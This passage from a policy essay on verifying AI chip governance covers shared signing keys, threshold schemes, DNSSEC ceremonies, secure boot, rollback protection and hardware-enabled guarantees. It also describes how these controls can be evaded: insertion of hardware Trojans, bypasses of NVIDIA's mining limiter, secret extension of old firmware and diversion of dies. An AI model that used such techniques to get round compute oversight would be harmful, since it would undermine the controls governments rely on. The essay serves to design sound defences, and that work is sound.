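The foundry or packager could hold the keys and records, since it handles the chips and already has most of the production data. TSMC works for many designers, so a signing authority there could cover most of the world's accelerators. According to Cankaya, Americans and Chinese could also both rely on a TSMC record without having to trust each other.

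The main objection is that the plant would be vouching for its own honesty. In *NTIA NoI*, a 2008 mailing-list message, an engineer raised the same problem about plans to let the organisations that edit the internet's central address file also sign it. The engineer compared this to a fox watching the hen house and pointed to options that gave the keys to a third party. A plant would also struggle to judge firmware it didn't write. TSMC would face pressure from both Beijing and Washington.

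**One government** could hold the keys and records. It can compel plants and designers within its borders to comply and punish them for lying. This arrangement suits export controls, where the United States mainly needs to satisfy itself that the rules are being followed. The government could go as far as the licensing scheme in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), in which a regulator decides whether to renew each chip's licence to run.

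The same power would let a government switch off a political opponent's computers, or an ally's during a trade dispute. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that device-by-device licences would give governments substantially more power over individual users. They describe a milder version in which a chip locks unless it is near an authorised server, so the government could choose where chips work but not which customers' chips work there.

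**Several governments could hold the keys and records jointly**, so that no single government could misuse them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how rival states could check each other's large AI projects. They warn that verification could centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would build multi-party approval into the chip, which would accept new firmware only if enough of the authorised parties had signed it.

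Joint control is slower, and a government that wants concessions can delay an urgent repair. Joint control also doesn't protect against a chip that its maker has sabotaged. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem with features built into chips, and suggest backing those features up with other checks, such as whistleblower programmes and devices that monitor traffic between chips.

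### Three signatures out of five

Suppose five governments each keep a signing key at home, and every accelerator carries the five matching public keys. The chip installs new firmware only if at least three of the governments have signed it. Two governments can't install anything by themselves, and a thief would have to steal keys from three countries. But if three governments refuse to sign, the other two can't fix even a serious flaw.

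Governments could also split one key into five shares, any three of which are enough to recover it. If the key were 7, for example, it could be the height at x = 0 of the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². The five governments would receive the heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three governments could trace it back to x = 0 and recover the 7. Two governments could not, because curves of this kind with any starting height can pass through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after division by a large prime, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

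Rival governments are probably better off with separate keys than with shares of a single key. With separate keys, everyone can see which governments signed, whereas a signature from a rebuilt key doesn't show whose shares were used. The machine that rebuilds the key also briefly holds all of it, although more advanced methods let the holders sign without assembling it.

If a scheme has n holders and needs k signatures, any k holders can misuse the power and any n − k + 1 can block its use. With five holders, those two numbers add up to six, so requiring more signatures makes misuse harder but deadlock easier.

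| Signatures needed | Holders who can misuse the power | Holders who can block it | Chance of misuse in a year | Chance of deadlock in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |

The last two columns assume that each government has a 5% chance per year of being hacked or corrupted, and a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign. They also assume that these failures are independent across governments, which is the weak point. If three of the five governments belong to one alliance, its leading member may be able to get all three signatures easily. The real chance of misuse would then be much closer to 5% than to 0.12%.

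Aarne and Petrie suggest that such a coalition could, for example, approve rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, or threaten to do so to make that country share its technology. A major power would therefore demand enough votes to block changes alone. They put this at n − k votes, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to approve a change, but it takes n − k + 1. If a change needs three of five votes, a country with two votes can't block it, because the other three are enough to approve it.

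They think the likely result is a small group of major powers, each with a veto, and suggest that smaller states could share one vote as a bloc. The drawback is that no new restriction can pass until the member least worried about AI agrees to it.

A veto gives a government much more power if chips stop working without regular renewals. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a subset of the governments, such as a majority, extend the current firmware when they can't all agree on a replacement. This makes a different kind of cheating possible. After everyone has approved stricter firmware, a few governments could secretly extend the old version and keep using it in their own data centres.

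*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that anyone can prove a signature exists by showing it, but proving that an update was never signed would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key. This makes cheating hard to rule out without some safeguard. One remedy the paper suggests is to keep each government's key in a device that gives every signature a serial number.

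A low threshold is the safer choice for permission to keep running. If a licence from any one of five governments is enough, a chip stops only if all five refuse. Petrie and colleagues also suggest limiting the damage by letting chips return permanently to a basic set of rules that restricts only cluster size.

The most important threshold may be the number of signatures needed to change the list of key holders. An update can change how a chip accepts later updates, so if three of five governments can approve one, they can remove the other two. Requiring all five signatures prevents this, but then nobody can remove a government that has lost its key and won't admit it. Requiring four signatures and several months' public notice would be a reasonable compromise.

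### How the internet shares its root key

Several parties have shared control of the root key for the internet's domain name system since 2010. This system turns names such as example.org into numeric addresses, and its security extension, DNSSEC, lets computers check that the answers are genuine. The signatures form a chain that ends in that single key.

Control of that key was disputed from the start. NTIA's *Public Comments Regarding the Deployment of DNSSEC* (2008), a page from the US Commerce Department, lists competing proposals from ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, and Verisign, the company that maintains the root file. Another option, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have split the key among several organisations, with a minimum number of fragments needed to rebuild it.

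ICANN's affiliate keeps the root key, and Verisign does the everyday signing with working keys. About four times a year, the affiliate holds a ceremony where it uses the root key to sign the working keys for the next three months. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers, none with ties to ICANN, the affiliate or Verisign, to activate the hardware security module. Seven other people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to recover that key.

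The officers are unpaid volunteers, and IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* calls for a geographically diverse group. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* also lists a witness who records every departure from the script, two people who open the safes, and an outside auditor. A chip scheme could copy nearly all of this for a few hundred thousand dollars a year, which is trivial next to the price of the chips.

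But staff can bypass the three-of-seven rule in an emergency. The officers' smart cards stay in deposit boxes at the ceremony site, and the published policy sets every card's PIN to 11223344. If the officers can't come and the signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open on camera. If staff can't enter either site, they can create a temporary root key elsewhere.

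Staff have had to improvise before. According to The Register (2020), they had to postpone the February 2020 ceremony because a safe wouldn't open. The pandemic then kept the officers from travelling to the next one. Kühne reports that four of them gave their credentials to staff, who stood in for them and signed enough material for nine months.

The staff's emergency powers make sense for the internet, because many people would lose access to websites and email if the signatures expired, and the officers mostly trust the staff. Rival governments could not accept the same arrangement. Both ceremony sites are in the United States, in California and Virginia, so the American government could send its own people to drill open the boxes. A chip scheme needs each government to keep its key on its own territory, so nobody can break a deadlock by opening a box.

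Changing the root key is also slow. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that staff generated the current key in April 2024. It took over on 11 October 2026, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, and the old key is due to be revoked in January 2027. The planned change took almost two and a half years, and ICANN still received reports of affected systems. Some chip proposals put the public key in permanent memory, where nobody could change it. Whoever held the matching private key would keep signing power over the chip for as long as it worked.

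### Which decisions governments have to share

Each government could sign the plants' keys separately every three months, so governments wouldn't need to share control of certificates. Each plant's hardware security module would then sign certificates for its chips, and inspectors would look for a certificate chain ending in their own government's root key. If China refused to recognise a plant, only Chinese inspectors would reject its chips. Signing nine months ahead, as ICANN did in 2020, would keep a short dispute from interrupting shipments, but a thief who stole a plant's key could also use it for longer.

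Revocation can work the same way when it only affects what an inspector believes. The United States can stop trusting a batch of certificates without anyone's permission, and China can go on trusting them. The countries have to decide jointly if revocation also slows or stops a chip, because it then binds a country that disagrees.

Joint control is hardest to avoid for firmware, because a chip can't run an American version and a Chinese version at once. The designer should write and sign each update, and the governments should add their signatures after examining it. Their review would delay security fixes by days or weeks. Some designers will find that delay intolerable, but without the review a rival government would have to accept updates it hasn't seen.

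### Checking records without opening them

Website certificates offer a precedent for limiting misuse of the power to issue chip certificates. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Google engineers responded by developing certificate transparency, a system that records certificates in public logs. In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec's Thawte business had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

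The logs made the false certificate hard to hide, though they didn't prevent it. A chip inspector should accept a certificate only if it comes with proof that it has been logged. A dishonest authority would then have to log its false certificates, and the log would show two certificates for one chip number or more certificates than packages.

Google caught Symantec because anyone could read the log, but chipmakers have good reasons to keep theirs closed. An open log would reveal yields and production volumes, and investors could use the volumes to work out NVIDIA's sales before it announces them. A list of buyers would reveal which companies were planning large data centres, and perhaps which militaries had bought chips and which sites an enemy could target with missiles.

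Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a fingerprint that wouldn't reveal even the size of each batch. Only inspectors with security clearance would see entries, and only when they needed them. Both sides are also more likely to believe a record that TSMC sealed before any dispute arose.

The plant can go further by hashing the buyer's name, the chip's number, its test results and the serial numbers of its parts separately, each with its own random number. Suppose an inspector finds chip 000417 in a data centre in Malaysia. The plant hands over the chip's number, the buyer's name and the random numbers used to hash them. The inspector repeats the hashing and confirms that the results match the recorded hashes, without seeing the test results.

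Inspectors can also check some totals this way, because with certain kinds of seal, anyone can add and subtract the numbers without opening them. The plant seals the number of dies it started, the number that passed and the number that failed. An inspector subtracts the second and third from the first, and the plant opens only the result. If it is zero, the inspector knows that the totals match without learning the yield.

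All three numbers could still be false, so someone has to count the rejected dies, and that count reveals the plant's yield. A few people will therefore have to learn the plant's secrets. They should work on site, take away only their conclusions, and accept a ban on working for the plant's competitors for some years.

Chip designers can help check the records because they already know some of the confidential information in them. NVIDIA knows how many chips it ordered from TSMC, so it could read the entries for its own products, without seeing AMD's, and report any it doesn't recognise.

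Someone should also record every search of the register. The records would help distinguish ordinary enforcement, such as a search for one missing chip, from likely spying, such as a search for every chip sold to a rival's defence ministry. Requiring two governments to approve each search should make the second kind easy to stop, but they would need to approve routine searches within hours to keep investigations moving.

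Corrections also need two signatures, one from the plant and one from an outside inspector, and neither signer should be able to erase anything. If a clerk enters the wrong buyer for chip 000417, the plant should add a new entry with the right name, the date and the reason, and leave the old one in place. A handful of corrections a month is probably the result of careless clerks, but a plant that makes 300 in the week before an inspection should have to explain them.

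## Fixing a feature in silicon or leaving it to firmware

Governments need to share control of firmware signatures only if the feature depends on firmware. A designer can instead build a rule into the circuit, which prevents a corrupt signer from changing the rule but also makes any mistake in it permanent.

### Four places to put a rule

Suppose a mandate limits each cluster to 1,000 accelerators. The designer could wire that limit into the circuit, store it in fuses, write it into the start-up code in the chip's read-only memory, or put it in firmware that a signed update can replace.

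| Where the rule is | Who can change it | How long a change takes | What happens to a flaw | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | The designer, in later chips only | Often years | It stays in every chip already made | Compare the design with scans of sample chips |
| Fuses | The plant, and later anyone with authority to blow more | About a second per chip | Blowing spare fuses may correct it | Read the fuses in sample chips |
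| Start-up code | The designer, in later chips only | Months or more | It stays in every chip already made | Read the code and compare it with sample chips |
| Updatable firmware | Whoever holds the signing keys | Days or weeks, plus installation | An update fixes it if owners install the update | Read each release and check its fingerprint by attestation |

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adding a hardware change to all leading accelerator designs would take roughly one to four years. Start-up code is also built into the masks used to make the chip, but changing it may require only one or two new masks.

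Fuses let a rule change in only one direction. If each blown fuse halves the cluster limit, the limit can fall from 1,000 to 500 and then to 250, but it can never rise again. The designer could instead have each blown fuse double the limit. Aarne and Petrie use the term "ratchet" for a rule that can only loosen. Owners would like such a rule because they wouldn't have to fear new restrictions, but governments couldn't tighten it in response to new evidence of danger.

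The four options also need different kinds of audit. Every die from one set of masks has the same circuit, so auditors can learn a lot about the rest by scanning a few random dies. Fuses can differ from chip to chip, and someone may blow more of them after sale, so auditors need larger samples and repeat visits. Attestation makes it easy to check the firmware on every chip, but somebody has to review each new release.

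### How secure boot and rollback protection work

A chip usually loads its firmware from memory that the owner can overwrite, so it has to check the firmware each time it starts. A typical sequence has six steps:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs its start-up code from read-only memory.
2. This code copies the firmware into memory inside the chip, so that nobody can swap it after the check.
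3. It hashes the public key supplied with the firmware and compares the result with a hash in the fuses. A match shows that the key belongs to the approved signer.
4. It uses the key to check the signature on the firmware.
5. It compares the firmware's version number with a minimum stored in the chip.
6. If everything is in order, the firmware starts and checks the next piece of code in the same way. Otherwise the chip stops or waits for valid firmware.

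The fifth step is rollback protection. Without it, an owner could reinstall an old release that has a known flaw but a valid signature. Suppose release 5 has a flaw that lets owners exceed the cluster limit, and release 6 fixes it. Once release 6 is running properly, the chip blows the sixth fuse in a set reserved for counting releases, and from then on it rejects any release numbered below 6. Nobody can lower that minimum. A set of 64 fuses would last 16 years at four such releases a year, but just over five years at one a month.

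The chip should wait a few days before blowing the fuse. If release 6 turned out to crash under heavy load, an owner whose chips had already blown it couldn't go back to release 5.

Rollback protection stops a state from installing an update, showing it to inspectors and then going back to the old release, but it doesn't make the state install the update. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could quietly delay the update until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules. Inspectors therefore need a deadline for each update and repeated checks on which version the chips are running.

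Someone with physical access can sometimes disturb a chip so that it accepts unsigned firmware. Repeating the important checks is a common defence, according to *Technical Options*. But even if every check works, secure boot shows only who approved the firmware. If the signer makes a mistake, takes a bribe or obeys a secret order, harmful code will pass all six steps.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

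In 2021 NVIDIA made such a mistake when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards for gamers. Miners were buying the cards in bulk, and gamers couldn't get them. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum, then the main currency mined on graphics cards, at about half speed. The driver, the software on the owner's computer that controls the card, would recognise the mining algorithm and slow it down. NVIDIA would sell miners a separate line of cards.

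Nvidia seemed confident that its limit on Ethereum mining would hold. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, the company said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop owners from removing the limit, and that going back to an older driver wouldn't get around it.

The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February. Less than three weeks later, NVIDIA accidentally gave developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked the complete code for limiting cryptocurrency mining (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The cards accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it. NVIDIA took it down, but people already had copies, which miners could use indefinitely because the driver had no expiry date. The damage was limited because some other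 checks still worked and the driver didn't run on Linux, which large miners preferred. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted card at around $5 a day, enough to recover its $329 list price in about nine weeks.

NVIDIA restored the limit on Ethereum mining in another driver. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* says NVIDIA required that driver for products shipped from mid-May. NVIDIA also extended the limit to new versions of three other models. The firmware in these new versions rejected any driver older than 466.71, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*.

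This was a form of rollback protection, but it came too late for cards that NVIDIA had already sold. The accidental driver also had a higher version number (470.05) than 466.71, so a simple comparison of the two would have let it through. A mandate should require a count of security releases that is separate from the ordinary version number and goes up whenever the signer approves something by mistake.

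Miners later bypassed NVIDIA's mining limit without the company's help. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that one program restored mining to 70% of full speed, and another then restored full speed on an RTX 3080 Ti. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reports that the full unlock came in May 2022 and worked on only some cards.

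NVIDIA itself removed the limit with a new driver that October, a month after Ethereum stopped using graphics cards for mining. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the driver by mining a similar currency and found that an RTX 3080 Ti's speed rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the release notes didn't mention the change.

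By then the limit was pointless, so its removal did no harm. But whoever signs the firmware could remove a governance feature the same way, in a routine update with no announcement. Attestation would show inspectors that the firmware had changed, but they would have to examine the new version to find out what had been removed.

The case is weaker evidence on whether a technical limit on accelerators could hold, because NVIDIA put the detection in software on the owner's computer and no inspector checked which driver miners used. An accelerator scheme could put the check in the chip's firmware and send inspectors. But an accelerator that rents for $2 an hour brings in $48 a day before costs, so its owner would have more to gain than a miner from defeating a limit.

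### A flaw that no update could fix

Code that nobody can change, by contrast, cannot be repaired if it has a flaw. In April 2018, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the start-up code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch games console. Anyone with physical access to an affected console could bypass secure boot and run their own software. Nintendo had sold more than 17 million consoles, and no update could repair them because the code was in read-only memory.

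The factory could correct small parts of the start-up code by blowing fuses, but only before a console left the plant. Nintendo was selling corrected consoles within months, but the old ones remained permanently vulnerable. Nintendo could still ban modified consoles from its online services when it detected them.

The same flaw in an accelerator would be much worse for a mandate. Firmware that starts after the flawed code can't be trusted to report on itself, so an inspector would have to doubt every chip of that model. The designer could leave some correction fuses open for use after sale, but the start-up code could then be changed, and governments would have to agree on who could authorise a correction.

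### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that adds two parts to an accelerator. The design's rules can change, but no single party can change them alone.

The guarantee processor is a small, general-purpose processor between the accelerator and the outside world. It monitors the data and instructions that go in and out, checks them against a set of rules and signs a statement of the result. It could confirm, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the model. If the scheme includes enforcement, it can also block work that breaks a rule. To let it spot-check the accelerator's calculations, *Technical Options* suggests making it powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units in an NVIDIA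 Blackwell chip, which is about 0.5% of the chip's capacity.

The secure enclosure surrounds both processors and their memory. If its sensors detect a break-in, it erases the secret keys, and it can also disable the accelerator permanently. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Sealing an accelerator in an enclosure is hard. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure. Parts also fail often. *Technical Options* cites a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A data centre would therefore need spare accelerators inside each enclosure, or a way to open it for repairs without giving the owner an excuse to tamper.

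As in the example of the five governments, a firmware update needs signatures from enough of the approving parties. The manufacturer installs these parties' public keys when it assembles the device. Replacing the firmware completely might require signatures from a large majority, while a small change to a numerical limit might require fewer.

Each firmware release also expires, perhaps after three months, and the accelerator stops working unless the owner installs a newer release or the approvers extend the old one. With a three-month limit, the driver NVIDIA released by accident would have stopped working by mid-June 2021. Expiry requires a reliable clock inside the device. Counting processor cycles would be simpler, but an owner could then leave chips idle to save up running time on an old release.

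Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that if expired devices fell back to a permanent set of basic rules, nobody could reliably fix a loophole in those rules later. The fallback would have the same weakness as the start-up code in the Switch.

Rival governments could audit the guarantee processor by reading its published design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They could also put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device and follow the majority when the results disagree. *Technical Options* warns that using three might make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator.

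### Built in, added as a chiplet or retrofitted

A guarantee processor on the accelerator's own die is the hardest to remove. The same masks print both, so nobody can divert a die before it gets its guarantee processor. Signals that stay inside the die are also difficult to intercept. But this version needs the most help from the designer and can't be added to existing chips, which would take years to replace. Outsiders would also struggle to audit it unless the designer kept it in a separate block and published that block's design.

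A chiplet is a small separate die that the packager places beside the main one. A different company could make it, and auditors could examine it without seeing NVIDIA's designs. The approach is vulnerable before packaging, because someone who obtained loose logic dies, as Huawei did, could package them without the chiplet. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the main die depend on the chiplet, perhaps by having the chiplet unlock the computing cores.

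The quickest hardware option is to retrofit a guarantee processor to existing servers. *Technical Options* favours replacing the network interface controller, the component that connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre, because it handles traffic between servers and can read accelerator memory. But the 72 Blackwell chips in one of NVIDIA's large racks also exchange data over faster links that bypass this controller. An owner may also be able to detach a retrofitted part or feed it false readings, so its security depends heavily on the enclosure.

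Using firmware alone would be quicker still. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers that rely on existing secure boot. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, one of which might be able to run the checks. But NVIDIA would have to sign the firmware, and outsiders would struggle to verify what code on a proprietary chip does.

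*Technical Options*, published in April 2025, aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. That was optimistic even by its own estimate that firmware or retrofitted parts would take two to four years if integration went smoothly. A government that wants verification in the next year or two will have to rely mostly on firmware, and should start work on the hardware at the same time.

### Which parts to fix and which to leave changeable

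The fixed parts should protect the device key, check signatures, keep the count of security releases and, if releases expire, keep time. These jobs change little over a chip's life, and all the other checks depend on them. The start-up code should do nothing else, because each extra function could introduce a permanent flaw.

Fuses suit settings that change once or a few times. For example, they can hold hashes of several signing keys. If someone steals the first key, blowing a fuse can retire it and switch the chip to the second, without replacing the chip.

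Location checks, reports on training runs and numerical limits belong in firmware, because people will find mistakes in them and AI will change. A limit on training compute that seemed strict when the designer wired it into the chip could be too loose a few years later, once better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute.

A scheme must control updates more strictly if the feature enforces rules than if it only reports. According to *Technical Options*, voluntary updates are enough for reporting, because the attestation shows which version a chip is running and the inspector can reject an old one. Enforcement needs compulsory updates, because an owner who prefers the old rules will otherwise keep them. A government that wants enforcement therefore has to accept expiry dates and the risk that accelerators will stop working when the approvers disagree.

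This division also means that a plant can certify a chip's circuit revision, start-up code and fuse settings when it ships, but not firmware signed a year later. The certification record should list those fixed parts and the minimum firmware version at shipment, and inspectors should use attestation to check every later release.

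## Guarding the production line against tampering and diversion

A certification record is accurate only if the plant printed the circuit the designer sent and recorded every die that left. A bribed employee, acting alone or with a few colleagues, might violate one of those conditions. A company under pressure from its government can order its staff to help with tampering or diversion, and it can falsify its own records. A state can do the same in several plants at once and jail anyone who reveals it.

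| Step | What someone could do | What they would gain | Who would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design files | Add or swap a few gates | A hidden flaw in every chip, such as a leaked key or a check that never runs | One person with access to the files |
| Masks | Make a second set and use it for part of a batch | Altered chips that a small sample may miss | Perhaps 5 to 10 people in the mask shop and production planning |
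| Fabrication | Run extra wafers | Dies that appear in no record | Perhaps 10 to 30, because many machines handle and log each wafer |
| Wafer test | Report good dies as scrap | Unrecorded dies without any extra wafers | Two or three who control the test results and the scrap |
| Storage and transport | Take dies before they have keys, or before a packager adds a separate security chiplet | Working dies without the feature | A few at the plant or the carrier, and a packager elsewhere |
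| Key installation | Copy keys, or get false ones certified | Software that passes as a genuine chip | One engineer with the right access |
| Packaging | Use an unrecorded die, or leave out the security chiplet | An accelerator that is missing from the register or ignores the rules | Perhaps 5 to 10 on the line and at final test |

Most of the headcounts are rough estimates. *Fab Forensics*, by Bloom, Narahari and Simha, supports two of them, arguing that a single rogue employee can tamper with a design file but that overbuilding (making more chips than the customer ordered) takes collusion.

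The more people who know about a secret, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking claims about chip production, among other things. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting the secret in a given year, a secret shared by 30 people has a 45% chance of coming out that year and a 95% chance over five years. If only one person knows, the five-year chance is 10%. A state can lower the 2% by threatening people, but it still needs the 30 people to run the wafers. It would probably prefer to lie about scrap, which needs fewer people and is easy to repeat.

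### How small a hardware Trojan can be

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a circuit. For *Designing and Implementing Malicious Hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues built a processor with a backdoor that gave an attacker complete access to the computer. The backdoor needed 1,341 extra gates, or several thousand transistors, compared with the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

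Becker and three co-authors (2013) showed how to tamper with a chip without adding any gates. They changed the dopants, small amounts of added material that determine how a transistor conducts, in existing transistors, so the wiring looks exactly as it should. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* reports that they tried this on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors.

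Tampering with the random number generator would be particularly harmful under a mandate, because a chip that creates its own device key relies on it. If a Trojan left only 32 bits of the key truly random, an attacker would have about 4 billion keys to try, which a server could do in a day or so. The output could still look random to a tester, because chips usually scramble the raw bits before using them. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) later showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can reveal the dopants, so the change can be detected, though it is hard to see.

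*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) described a Trojan that needs as little as one added gate. It collects a little electric charge each time a particular wire switches. The charge leaks away in normal use, but a program that repeats an unusual series of commands can build up enough to trip the circuit and take control of the processor. Ordinary testing would almost never run that series. The team built the backdoor into a real chip, according to Communications of the ACM.

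Later research has shown how little time and help an insider needs. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) simulated an attack by one dishonest foundry worker who has the finished layout but none of the designer's other files. They used a feature of commercial design software, intended for last-minute corrections, to add Trojans to four encryption circuits on a 65-nanometre chip. They estimated that the whole job would take a little over an hour. When the encryption circuit is idle, the Trojan varies the chip's power consumption in a pattern that reveals the secret key two bits per reading, so a 256-bit key would take 128 readings. The attack worked on every sample they tested.

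Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied the ready-made cells from which designers assemble a chip. In microscope images of chips made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, they found pairs of cells that look nearly identical but do opposite things. By swapping such cells, they created a backdoor in a small open-source processor, and one person with access to the design files could do the same. The pairs were most common at 28 nanometres, which is a worrying sign for AI accelerators, although these use much finer processes than the study covered. *CITADEL* (2026) shows that language models can now generate Trojans in design code, which probably lowers the skill needed to insert one.

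Most of these demonstrations used small processors or single encryption circuits. An accelerator has far more circuitry to search, but the attacker only has to find the part that holds the key. A published design such as Caliptra makes that part easier to recognise.

### Protecting the design

The defences with the least overhead limit the space and wiring an attacker can use. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) says the hardest part of adding a Trojan is finding empty space for it and wiring it to something important. In *T-TER*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) surround the important wires with guard wires so that a Trojan can't be connected to them. This adds about 1% overhead, and they report that it defeats even the tiny Trojan from *A2*.

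Changing dopants or swapping cells requires no new wiring, so guard wires don't protect against these attacks. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers avoid look-alike cells in sensitive products, with little increase in area or loss of speed. They also say that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control of the manufacturing process.

**Tamper-evident logs.** Foundries have good reasons to edit a customer's design file, for example to widen lines that their machines can't print, and a dishonest employee can hide a change among these edits. Bloom and colleagues propose a log that works like this:

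1. A security chip in the editing workstation hashes the editing software and the designer's file.
2. It hashes each set of edits together with the previous hash, the employee's login, the location and the time. Nobody can then remove an edit without changing every later hash.
3. The designer receives the signed log, repeats the hashing and looks through the edits.
4. The foundry prints the final hash on the masks, so every chip carries it.

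Storing three full log entries on the chip takes 936 transistors per mask, a negligible number for an accelerator. Checking the foundry's changes would be a much greater burden. On a leading-edge process, the foundry adjusts nearly every shape in the design file, so the designer would have to find one malicious change among billions of harmless ones. Foundries also treat many of these adjustments as trade secrets. The scheme assumes that the fab's owner is honest, so it protects well against a bribed engineer but poorly against a company that controls the logging machines.

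**Split manufacture** divides production so that no single plant has the whole design. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a second, trusted plant adds the rest. The foundry can't sell working extra chips and would find it harder to work out where to insert a Trojan. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports test chips with almost no faults and a performance loss of about 5%.

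The missing wires may not stay secret, because design software tends to place connected cells close together. Some researchers in the survey claim to have reconstructed nearly all the hidden connections, while others had little success. The two plants also need compatible processes, and their owners must be willing to work on each other's wafers. TSMC seems unlikely to hand half-finished wafers to a competitor when the resulting chip would be 5% slower. *SAFE-SiP* (2025) adds that the two sets of layers may align poorly, which could reduce yield.

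Splitting the work at packaging is more realistic, since packagers already join parts from different plants. The designer can move some of the connections between dies into the interposer and have another company make it. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that trusted domestic plants could use older processes to make interposers that contain security circuits.

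**Logic locking** is supposed to make surplus or stolen dies useless. The lock is built into the circuit itself, unlike the tokens that let a chip move between manufacturing stages. For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 only when inputs a and b are both 1. The designer adds a gate that reverses the output whenever a key bit is 1, so the circuit works properly only if that bit is 0. With 128 such gates, some designed to require a 1 instead, there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. The designer loads the key after manufacture, and the foundry never sees it.

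An attacker with the design and a working chip can work out the key by testing inputs. Setting a and b to 1 produces a 1, which shows that the key bit is 0. For larger circuits, software finds inputs for which the remaining possible keys would produce different outputs, so each test can eliminate many keys. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) reports that this method broke the early locks and that analysis of the circuit's structure broke several later ones.

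Some attacks don't need a working chip. In *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025) describe one that works out the keys of some recent locks with up to 100% accuracy. They propose encrypting the circuit's logic instead, but they tested this only on standard benchmark circuits that are tiny compared with an accelerator. Activation is another weak point. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) reports that in EPIC, the first locking scheme against overbuilding, an attacker who intercepted messages between the foundry and the designer could activate extra chips.

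A lock might still delay a thief, but a regulator shouldn't let a plant count its dies less carefully because they are locked. A lock also offers no protection when the designer is part of the scheme, as Sophgo apparently was.

### Watching the plant

Baker adapts several methods from nuclear arms control to chip plants. The most intrusive is perimeter monitoring. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant and checked what came out of its gates. At a chip plant, monitors would look for unrecorded chips leaving and undeclared chipmaking machines arriving.

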